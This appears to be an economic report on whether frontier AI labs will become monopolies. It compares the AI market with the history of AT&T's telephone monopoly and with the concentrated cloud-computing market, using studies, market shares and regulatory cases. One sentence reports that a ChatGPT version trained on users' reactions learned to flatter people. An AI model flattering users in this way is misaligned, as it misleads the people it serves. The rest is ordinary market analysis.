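Goldstein and Salib note that within two or three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) all had a credible claim to the world's best model. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist, because its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway, although both relied on investment from large technology companies.

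Their explanation combines two properties of training. One is algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $50 million eight months later and $12.5 million after two years.

Rivals can also catch up because returns to compute diminish steeply. Performance follows a power law, P = k × Cᵃ, where C is training compute and a is a small fraction. If a were 0.1, doubling performance would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79 percent of its performance. If sixteen months of algorithmic progress then made the rival's compute go four times as far, it would be equivalent to 40 percent of the leader's original compute, and the rival would reach 91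 percent of the leader's original performance. A follower can thus get close to an older frontier model with a small fraction of the compute.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is Goldstein and Salib's main example. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train and was the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek published V3, which was far better than GPT-4 and cost a little over $5 million to train. Critics answered that the $5 million excludes the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but point out that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. The objection still matters for a developer that wants to keep up with the frontier, because it has to do some new research for every model.

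Anthropic expected its lead to be short. In June 2026 it extended access to Mythos, its most powerful line of models at the time, to about 150 more organisations so they could prepare their defences. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports the company's warning that many other developers might have models of that class within six to twelve months. Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger, since it wanted those organisations to act quickly, but it was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to make its lead sound longer. The estimate is therefore probably honest. It is close to the six months that Goldstein and Salib give for open-weight models.

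User data could still protect a leader, as Narechania argued, because the first company in a market can collect it before its rivals. Goldstein and Salib think this mattered more when models improved mainly by learning from human text. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math problem, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. Progress then depends on how many good problems and practice environments a lab's engineers can build. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of ChatGPT learned to flatter people.

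The growth of agents may revive, in a different form, the argument that a lab with more customers gains an advantage from their data. Menlo Ventures reports that agents produce 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and that sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. When an agent repairs a program for a customer, the customer's tests show whether the repair worked, so the record of the job resembles the practice problems used in reinforcement learning. A lab with more such customers would have more to train on, if they let it use the records. Goldstein and Salib consider a similar case, a model that learns an electrician's work by directing a person on video, and doubt that the amount of data would be the limiting factor even then. Neither side has measurements that would settle the question.

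Their last argument is that products differ, so customers who value different things in a model will not all choose the same supplier, even if one is cheaper or better on average. The large overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers fits this well.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, very large AI companies could have little market power. They imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds profits to about 1 percent of sales, as in American grocery stores, so each company makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are today.

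### Cheaper models, but most money goes to the best ones

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For some scores it has fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

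The average price customers pay has fallen much less. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a fall of 41 percent. At that rate the price would fall roughly threefold in a year. The average dropped another 21 percent in the month before Kharazian's November report. The gap between threefold and 13-fold exists largely because many customers move to this year's best model when last year's becomes cheap, instead of buying the same ability for less.

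In Kharazian's data, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, took 69.5 percent of business spending in October, up from 67.7 percent in September. The average token price was falling quickly at the time, so cheaper alternatives were available.

By Menlo Ventures' count, open-weight models rose from 11 to 19 percent of enterprise usage in a year but stayed at 4 percent of spending. If both percentages describe the same customers, a unit of work on a closed model costs nearly six times as much as one on an open-weight model. Customers still choose closed models for about four-fifths of their usage. Some of the price difference is due to the cost of running larger models, and some is what customers will pay for better results.

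A small difference in ability can be worth a large difference in price when an agent works alone. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and a mistake at any step spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of its tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent. The power law makes it cheap to get within a few percentage points of the leader, but customers may be paying mostly for those last few points. Engineering teams, which use agents heavily, accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department.

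Demand may shift towards cheaper models as AI spreads beyond engineering. Customer service and support teams' share of assigned spending rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects these teams to prefer fast, inexpensive models. So far their spending has not grown the way engineering's did early in the year.

These figures weaken Goldstein and Salib's conclusion more than their account of how followers catch up. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge high prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. That seems right, but customers currently spend most of their money on those tasks. In early 2026, Anthropic earned a wide margin over the cost of serving customers, though it spent most of that on research. The margin in their 2045 scenario is thin. A lab that is always six months ahead can earn high margins indefinitely, even if each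 of its models is obsolete within a year. Whether a monopoly follows depends on whether the same lab stays ahead, and so far none has.

### Using AI to do AI research

One lab could pull ahead if its best model helps it build the next one. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

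Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on using AI models to speed up the research that produces better models. Mowshowitz, who read its share filing closely, concludes that "closing the loop" in this way is the core plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In November, Anthropic amended the filing to add that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but they can also be sued for inventing them.

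Faster research could make a leader's head start more valuable without lengthening it. Suppose the best model's ability doubles every year and a follower is six months behind. The leader's model is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI assistance cuts the doubling time to three months for every lab that reaches a certain point, the follower still reaches that point six months after the leader, but by then the leader's model is four times as capable. The larger gap would matter much more to customers and to anyone worried about a single company's power.

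Rivals' engineers can benefit from a lab's best model if the lab sells it as soon as it is ready. If the lab keeps the model to itself for some months, only its own researchers benefit. OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher was roughly level in early summer 2026, then nearly quadrupled by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that the rise began when employees got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Willison also published a proposal to stop the leader from pulling away, in which the lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could.

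The effect may not be decisive yet. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code in June, yet the company lost ground to OpenAI over the next three months, which is hard to reconcile with a runaway lead. Both labs were using AI for research by then, so this mainly suggests that two labs with similar tools can still trade places.

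### Computing power and existing customers

A company with far more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, and the companies with the most room to spend are not the current leaders. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI with an immense advantage in compute. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October, and he expects competition among three companies to lower OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's lead possibly "fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand. In the near term, compute is more likely to help challengers catch up than to protect Anthropic. Over a longer period, it would still limit the contest to the few companies that can pay for it.

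Google and Microsoft can also sell AI to customers who already use their office software and clouds, and who may choose a familiar supplier over the best model. This probably explains why Google was the main agent platform for 24 percent of the companies in VentureBeat's survey but received only 9 percent of API spending. Still, these existing customers have not been enough for Google to hold the most lucrative business. Its share of API spending was more than twice as large in 2025, when it had the same office software and cloud.

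### Consolidation after a bust

Rivals could keep pace technically and still disappear if their funding runs out. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Demand was already slowing in the autumn of 2026. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers grew by 1.65 percent in October, and engineering teams were spending less than at their summer peak. Menlo Ventures counts $1.70 of industry revenue for every dollar that companies spent on developing models this year, and that revenue also has to pay for the chips that run them. A lab with fixed payments for computing power has little financial margin if its sales stop growing.

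Anthropic is in a better position than most because it holds $131 billion, nearly twice what it owes for capacity over the next year. The developers of open-weight models look more exposed. They provide much of the cheap competition in Goldstein and Salib's argument but collect only about 4 percent of enterprise spending, so many depend on investors or on a parent company's other business. If that funding ended, their published models would remain free to use but would fall further behind each month, and leading labs would have less reason to cut prices.

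Merger law offers less protection in a bust than in normal times. By Menlo Ventures' market-share figures, if Google bought OpenAI, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise by 558 points (2 × 31 × 9), to about 4,600. US agencies would ordinarily presume such a merger illegal. But a buyer can argue that its target would otherwise fail and has no other reasonable buyer, which would be true more often in a bust.

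## What does the history of telephone service show?

The US telephone industry went from one supplier to thousands and back to one dominant company, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), in about forty years. AT&T owned most of the local companies known as the Bell System, and it kept its monopoly until the government broke it up in 1984. It owed its position largely to buying rivals, refusing to connect their customers and winning the support of regulators. Economists have often used AT&T as an example of a natural monopoly, but running two networks in the same town cost less than its supporters believed.

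### How Bell lost its monopoly and regained it

Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept other companies out of the telephone business until 1893. Richard Gabel (1969) reports in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920* that Bell's shareholders earned about 46 percent a year on their investment during that time, while the number of telephones grew by only 6 percent a year in the last decade. When the patents expired, thousands of independent companies started, many in small towns that Bell had ignored. In the years Gabel lists between 1895 and 1905, the number of telephones grew by 18 to 48 percent annually. By 1907 the independents had 3.0 million telephones and Bell had 3.1 million. Bell's average revenue per telephone had fallen from $88 to $43 in twelve years.

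Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, argued that the company's own cost savings had lowered prices. Between 1894 and 1909, Bell's business rates fell almost as much in towns without a rival (47 percent) as in towns with one (48 percent). But a company may also cut prices to keep a rival away, and Gabel found no comparable savings during the patent monopoly.

A comparison with Europe suggests that competition made telephones more common. According to David Gabel's *The Cost of Competition in the Telephone Industry* (1992), telephones were about as common in Europe as in the United States until Bell's patents expired, after which they became more common in the United States. Within Europe, telephones were most common in Sweden, where a private and a public company competed in Stockholm, and in Denmark, which had several regional companies.

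Bell generally refused to connect its network to the independents' networks. In 1902, 451 of the 1,002 larger towns with telephones had at least two telephone companies, but anyone who wanted to reach every telephone in town had to rent one from each company. About 15 percent of customers in such towns did so.

Under Vail, AT&T began buying its competitors instead of trying to outbuild them. The government sued, and in December 1913 AT&T settled with a letter from its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury. AT&T promised to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, to sell the telegraph company Western Union, and not to buy telephone companies if the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, as *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment* explains. The settlement did not cover calls between rival networks in the same town, so customers there still needed two telephones to reach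 people on both.

Congress released AT&T from the Kingsbury Commitment in 1921 with a law that let telephone companies merge if regulators approved. Regulators approved 271 of the next 274 acquisitions, according to the website History of Computer Communications. By 1939 Bell had 83 percent of the country's telephones, as Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* reports.

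### Cost or conduct?

Supporters of regulated monopoly argued that a second network wasted money, but engineers disagreed about how much. Albert Allen, whose work AT&T endorsed, estimated that 69 percent of the investment in towns with two networks was wasteful duplication. Gansey Johnston, a spokesman for the independents, thought that competition raised investment per customer by only 17 percent.

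David Gabel tested these claims using the 1910 accounts of AT&T's subsidiary in Wisconsin. He compared 67 of its local networks and separated the cost of poles and underground conduit, which a second company has to duplicate, from the cost of connecting each customer. If one company had served each town that had two, the fixed cost per Bell customer would have fallen from $1.51 to $0.78 a year. The 73-cent saving is less than 4 percent of the $19.50 a year it cost to serve one more customer. Most of a telephone network consists of lines to individual customers, so two companies that split a town each need only about half of those lines.

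Bell also spent more than competition required. Its investment was $26.85 higher for each customer that an independent company served, because Bell built enough capacity for the whole town. A director of another Bell company said his firm responded aggressively to new competitors "as a warning to other investors". The study covers one state with mostly small towns, and duplicate networks may have cost more in a big city.

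Network effects were a better argument for a single system than cost, since people wanted to be able to call everyone. But competing companies can offer that if they connect their networks, as mobile operators do today. The legal handbook chapter *Regulation of and Monopolization in Telecom and Media Markets* describes how the independents lacked uniform technical standards and struggled to join their regional systems, so connecting them with Bell would have taken more than Bell's consent.

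Regulation then made the monopoly harder to challenge. Almost every state had a utility commission by 1920, and a new company often needed the commission's permission to serve a town. It is unclear how AT&T would have fared without these rules, but the evidence from Wisconsin suggests that cost alone would not have driven out its rivals.

### Microwave links and the breakup

Microwave radio let companies carry calls between cities through a chain of towers instead of a cable. In August 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed Microwave Communications, Inc., later known as MCI, to build a link between Chicago and St Louis, despite objections from AT&T and Western Union.

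MCI's entry does not prove that long-distance service had stopped being a natural monopoly, because regulators had kept long-distance prices above cost so that AT&T could charge less for local service. If AT&T carried a call for 10 cents and charged 20, a newcomer could spend 12 cents on the same call, charge 15 and make a profit. Customers would have welcomed the lower price even though the call cost more to carry.

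MCI still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers. In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T for refusing to connect competing long-distance companies and other manufacturers' equipment, and for buying most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. William Baxter, the official who led the case at trial, believed that regulation created an incentive to monopolize. If regulators limit what a company earns from local service, the company can gain by using its local lines to favour its less regulated businesses.

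AT&T agreed to a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, in January 1982. Two years later it gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional firms known as the Baby Bells. These firms had to offer every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs.

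### Was Bell a natural monopoly?

AT&T argued during the case that it was a natural monopoly. Two economists working for the government, Evans and Heckman, tested this claim in *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (1984). They used annual data on the Bell System from 1947 to 1977 to estimate how Bell's total cost depended on the prices of capital, labour and materials, the quantities of local and long-distance service, and the state of technology. They then calculated whether two firms could have produced Bell's output more cheaply by splitting it.

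Evans and Heckman estimated that two firms would have cost 8 to 25 percent less than one in 1961 for every split they tried, although none of these estimates was statistically different from zero. The largest estimated saving ranged from 13 percent in 1958 to 59 percent in 1976. One reliably cheaper split is enough to reject AT&T's claim, and in about half of the years the largest saving was more than twice its standard error, a common threshold for reliability.

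Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988), in *More on Breaking Up Bell*, reached the opposite conclusion for all twenty years. They used a similar equation but estimated it by goal programming, which fits a cost curve as closely as possible to the observed costs without letting it rise above them. The curve therefore represents the lowest cost at which Bell could have operated. By their estimate, even the best two-way split would have raised costs by 11 percent in 1958 and by 86 percent in 1974. They also criticized the earlier equation for underestimating Bell's costs in every year up to 1958 and overestimating them in every year from 1969.

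Evans and Heckman (1988) replied in *Rejoinder—Natural Monopoly and the Bell System* that the difference came from the constraints each side had imposed, not from goal programming. In the most comparable version by Charnes and his colleagues, two firms were cheaper in every year after 1961. Evans and Heckman also showed that their own method could easily give opposite results. In one version of their equation, a single firm was cheaper in every year, but two firms were cheaper in every year once they allowed for errors that carry over from one year to the next.

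Both sides tried to estimate at least 21 quantities from 31 years of data, in which output, prices and technology all rose smoothly together. Evans and Heckman called the data fragile and argued that AT&T had the burden of proof and had not met it. That was a good legal argument, but it does not show that two firms would have been cheaper. Later economists who fitted other equations to the Bell data also disagreed with one another. A similar test of AI would have even less data, since frontier labs' public accounts cover only a few quarters.

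### What the 1956 and 1982 decrees did to innovation

A cost test holds technology fixed, but competition may change how quickly technology improves. Two studies of AT&T's antitrust settlements measured this by counting patents.

The government had first tried to separate AT&T from Western Electric in 1949. It settled in 1956 without a breakup, after the Defense Department lobbied to keep Bell whole. Instead, AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compares how often other companies cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents from other owners. Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 in total, in the five years after the settlement. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32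 percent, and large, older companies by about 6 percent. Citations to the two groups of patents followed the same trend before 1956 and converged again around 1961, roughly when the Bell patents expired, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021).

The gain came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, although that was the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's local companies still connected only telephones made by Western Electric, so competitors could use Bell's inventions but not sell telephones to Bell's customers.

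The 1984 breakup changed the telephone industry. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patenting in fields where Bell had been active before the lawsuit with patenting in closely related fields where it had not. The two groups had followed similar trends since 1970. From 1982 to 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19 percent higher than the comparison predicted (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

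Other companies produced all of the increase. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year (24 percent) than Watzinger and Schnitzer would have expected without a breakup, but they filed about 16 more heavily cited patents. The second result matters because many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. One explanation is that a monopolist gains little by replacing its own products. A Bell engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they worried that people would make fewer calls if they thought they might be recorded.

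Equipment makers had a stronger reason to invent once they could sell to the Baby Bells. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of firms making telephone equipment rose by 56 percent between 1982 and 1987. Research spending at other telecommunications companies rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales.

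The estimate of Bell's own decline is less certain than the overall increase. IBM makes up nearly half of the comparison group, and the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If IBM patented more after that threat ended, the comparison overstates Bell's losses. New rules on software patents and data services might also explain some of the overall increase, but the increase is still 16 percent when Watzinger and Schnitzer leave out both kinds of patent.

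The breakup combined separate ownership, equal access and a ban on manufacturing, and the patent data cannot show how much each contributed. This limits the lessons for proposals to separate the layers of the AI stack. Separation probably contributed, since the FCC had spent decades trying to open these markets with rules alone. Still, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) cautions that a breakup can be enormously costly and should be used only when less costly remedies would not work.

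### Leasing the network to rivals

The 1982 decree opened long-distance service to competition but left each Baby Bell with a near-monopoly on local calls. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress tried to open local service too. The Act required the established local companies to connect competitors' calls and to lease them parts of the network, such as the line to a customer's home, at prices based on cost. Regulators call this kind of leasing unbundling. In return, a Baby Bell could offer long-distance service in its own region once it had opened its local market.

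The FCC based the lease prices on what an efficient new network would cost, rather than on what the companies had spent. The Supreme Court upheld this method in 2002, but courts repeatedly rejected the FCC's rules on which parts the companies had to lease. By the end of 2004, competitors served nearly a fifth of US telephone lines, roughly half of them by leasing a complete package of line and switching equipment. The FCC then stopped requiring the companies to lease switching equipment, so new competitors could no longer offer service without their own equipment.

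Economists still disagree about whether unbundling worked. Supporters argue that leasing lets a newcomer win customers before it builds a network, and that the competition pushes the established company to improve its own. Critics argue that leasing discourages both from building. Suppose a telephone company can spend $100 million on a fibre network that is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $60 million. The average is $105 million, so the company builds it. If competitors can lease the network at cost whenever it succeeds, the company gets only $100 million in the good case and still gets $60 million in the bad one. The average falls to $80 million, and the company does not build. *The Effect of Sunk Costs in Telecommunications Regulation* makes this argument against the FCC's prices. Regulators could address it by adding a premium for risk to the lease price, but they would have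 to estimate the right premium.

The dispute is hard to settle from the data. The Act took effect during an investment boom, and the crash that followed bankrupted many of the new local companies, regardless of lease prices. Households were also replacing their landlines with mobile phones and service from cable companies, which already had wires into most homes. Much of the lasting competition came from these other networks rather than from leased lines.

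Meanwhile, the Bell companies merged. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T, its former parent, and took its name. It bought BellSouth a year later. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX and the independent GTE, became Verizon, and then bought MCI. The seventh Baby Bell, US West, became part of the company now called Lumen. The original AT&T had stopped seeking new household customers in 2004, when it was about to lose its right to lease complete packages at regulated prices.

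The Baby Bells mostly served different regions, so these mergers did not turn two local networks into one. Cost savings from joining neighbouring territories do not show that one company should serve the whole country, so the mergers do not prove that telephone service was always a natural monopoly, although some people see them as proof. The purchases of AT&T and MCI did reunite local and long-distance service, which the 1982 decree had separated. By then a household could often call through a cable or mobile company instead, so controlling the local line gave the owner less power than it had in 1974.

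### Comparing telephone service with AI

| Question | Telephone service | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the fixed cost compared with demand? | Small in the Wisconsin towns, where one network instead of two would have saved less than 4 percent of the cost of serving a customer | Large: a second lab with Anthropic's research budget would have added about 80 percent to the cost of serving its customers in the first half of the year |
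| How long does the asset last? | Decades for poles, conduit and cable | Months for a leading model, and a few years for chips |
| Can one firm serve everyone? | Yes, by building a line to each customer | Yes, if it can rent enough chips |
| How costly is switching? | High while networks refused to connect, since a customer who left lost contact with everyone on the old network | Lower: about half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI |
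| Who controls the inputs that rivals need? | Bell, through its local lines | Nvidia for chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing |

By the first measure, AI looks more like a natural monopoly than early telephone service did. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic was spending on models it had not yet sold, while the Wisconsin company was maintaining a network it had already built. Towns could afford two telephone networks but usually ended up with one, so a market can become a monopoly even when having a second supplier wastes little money.

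Bell's advantage came mainly from the last two rows of the table. Its customers could not call people on a rival's network, and rivals could not reach Bell's customers without Bell's lines. AI customers do not depend on one another in this way. But if a lab's tools for building agents stopped working with other labs' models, customers who switched labs would lose those tools, much as people who gave up a Bell telephone in 1905 lost the ability to call Bell's customers.

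Google is closest to Bell's position, because it sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it in developing AI models. Bell had a strong motive to refuse its rivals a connection, and Google could gain in the same way by giving its own models priority when chips are scarce. But a long-distance company in the 1970s usually had only one route into a customer's home, whereas Anthropic also buys capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

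## What does cloud computing show?

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. No patent or law kept rivals out, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google take about 60 percent of worldwide cloud spending. Some lab leaders and investors expect the AI market to end up the same way, with a few profitable companies and no monopoly. The comparison works well for the cost of entering the market but less well for customers, who almost never leave a cloud provider yet often pay two AI labs at once.

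### Three large providers

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The market shares below are estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The revenue and profit figures come from company results reported in Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026).

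| | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Operating margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% | $46.0bn | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% | $33.2bn | Not published |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | $30.7bn | 36% |

A year earlier, margins were 35 percent at AWS and 24 percent at Google Cloud, whose results include its office software. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the three companies' combined share rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025. The share then slipped back to 61 percent. Oracle and Alibaba come next with 4 percent each.

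In the worldwide cloud market, the three leaders' shares add about 1,300 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and no other company adds more than 16. The market is much less concentrated than business spending on AI models, which scores about 4,100 on Menlo Ventures' figures. Regional cloud markets can be more concentrated. In 2024, Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40 percent of basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, so those two companies alone added at least 1,800 points to the index.

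### Why there are so few

Amazon was first to enter cloud computing. The investor Elad Gil recalls in *AI Platforms, Markets, & Open Source* that Microsoft launched Azure four years after the first part of AWS, and that Google needed several years to offer a reasonably complete service even though it already had the data centres. Both Microsoft and Google could afford to wait for customers.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that data centres, networks and servers are largely sunk costs, and that larger providers have lower average costs. Size also helps with chips. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in one quarter of 2026. These companies also design their own chips to replace some of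 Nvidia's. The savings from size are probably smaller than a water company's, because a provider with twice as many customers needs nearly twice as many servers. They make it hard to be a small cloud company, but they don't favour having only one large provider.

Customers also want a wide range of services. Besides computing and storage, the large providers sell databases, security tools and systems for building software, many of which work differently on each cloud. A company that builds its software around one provider's database has to rewrite some of that software to switch providers, and its engineers may not know the new system.

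Providers have also charged egress fees for moving data out of their clouds. Suppose a company stores a million gigabytes with one provider and the fee is 5 cents a gigabyte. Moving everything to a competitor costs $50,000 once. Leaving the data in place but sending a tenth of it to a competitor's software every day costs about $1.8 million a year. The fee can therefore discourage customers from using two clouds more than it discourages them from switching.

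Discounts seem to matter less. Many providers charge less if a customer promises to spend a certain amount, which can influence where the customer runs its software. The CMA concluded that rivals could profitably compete against these discounts and that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form.

Microsoft has a further advantage because many companies depend on its software, such as Windows Server. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. If Microsoft sells a licence to its cloud customers for £100 and charges AWS £120, AWS has to absorb the £20 or lose the customer. The CMA estimated AWS's and Google's margins on services that include this software and found them consistent with partial foreclosure.

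Competition among the three has not made cloud services steadily cheaper. The CMA found that some prices had risen in recent years while others had fallen, and that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

### The UK investigation

The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch provider each year. Low switching alone does not prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay. But many customers told the CMA that the cost of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefit. Large customers were more likely to use several clouds but still tended to spend most of their money with one.

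UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. If prices were 5 percent above the competitive level, customers would have paid about £500 million too much (10.5 – 10.5/1.05). The 5 percent is an illustration from the CMA's report, and the CMA did not estimate how much weak competition costs customers.

The CMA's investigators recommended that its board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, a legal designation that would let the CMA set binding rules for each company. Both companies objected, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. Some providers had told the CMA that AI was changing how cloud companies compete, but the CMA replied that AI had not yet made a material difference, because few customers chose a cloud for its AI and those renting AI chips were mainly model developers.

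The providers' argument looks stronger a year later. AWS captured only about a fifth of the growth in worldwide spending between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, well below its 29 percent share at the start, while Google Cloud's revenue doubled. In a market growing this fast, new spending can shift market shares even if almost no customers switch providers. But most of the share AWS lost went to Google, so the three companies' combined share fell little.

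In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open a cloud investigation under its new powers for now. It accepted voluntary changes from AWS and Microsoft, listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), and reviewed progress in October.

| Problem found in 2025 | What AWS and Microsoft have done | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for switching | Both waive them for at least 180 days, even if a customer moves only one service | The cost of rewriting software |
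| Fees for using several clouds | Both cap them at cost, and AWS planned a free allowance on its direct links | Some charge for frequent transfers |
| Services that do not work together | Both have linked data centres to rivals' and take requests for better connections | Managing logins and access across clouds, and moving systems without extra work |
| Microsoft's software licences | No material progress by March | A separate CMA case |

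That separate case covers Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and its databases. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that field, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disagreed and said its products, including its AI assistant Copilot, were open and worked with others, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease*. AWS welcomed the October review and cited its investment in tools that work across clouds.

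Smaller rivals doubt that voluntary steps will be enough. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, said that arrangements outside the formal regime would have no real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the end of data-transfer fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address large providers' bundling of their products. The CMA's evidence partly supports them, since free transfers don't make software built for a single cloud easier to move. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) reports that in November the CMA was still asking developers how easily they could switch, with answers due on 3 December.

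### New companies in the AI boom

The AI boom has let new companies into the cloud business despite these barriers. GPU clouds, also called neoclouds, mainly rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that labs use to train and run models. CoreWeave, the largest, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about 2 percent of the world market, or roughly $3 billion, and SpaceXAI had 3 percent.

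GPU clouds such as CoreWeave avoided the barriers that protect the leading cloud providers. A lab training a model needs many chips in one place and has little use for databases and office tools. A GPU cloud can therefore fill its data centres with a few large contracts, without persuading thousands of businesses to move their software. The CMA considered renting AI chips a poor substitute for ordinary cloud services, so CoreWeave's growth is weak evidence that a newcomer could take AWS's existing customers.

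GPU clouds still needed a lot of money, and Nvidia had a reason to help. The largest cloud companies are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, while GPU clouds are not. GPU clouds and AI labs bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter, or 44.1 percent of the total, down from 45.3 percent in the second. Nvidia has tightened its financing terms for GPU clouds, and Tunguz thinks this risks making it more dependent on customers who want to replace its chips.

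John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Their product is scarce for now, but their customers could later rent from a larger provider. Newcomers that entered on a supplier's credit during the shortage may not survive after it ends. GPU clouds are therefore clearer evidence that newcomers with enough funding can enter the market than that they can stay in it.

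### Will AI look like cloud?

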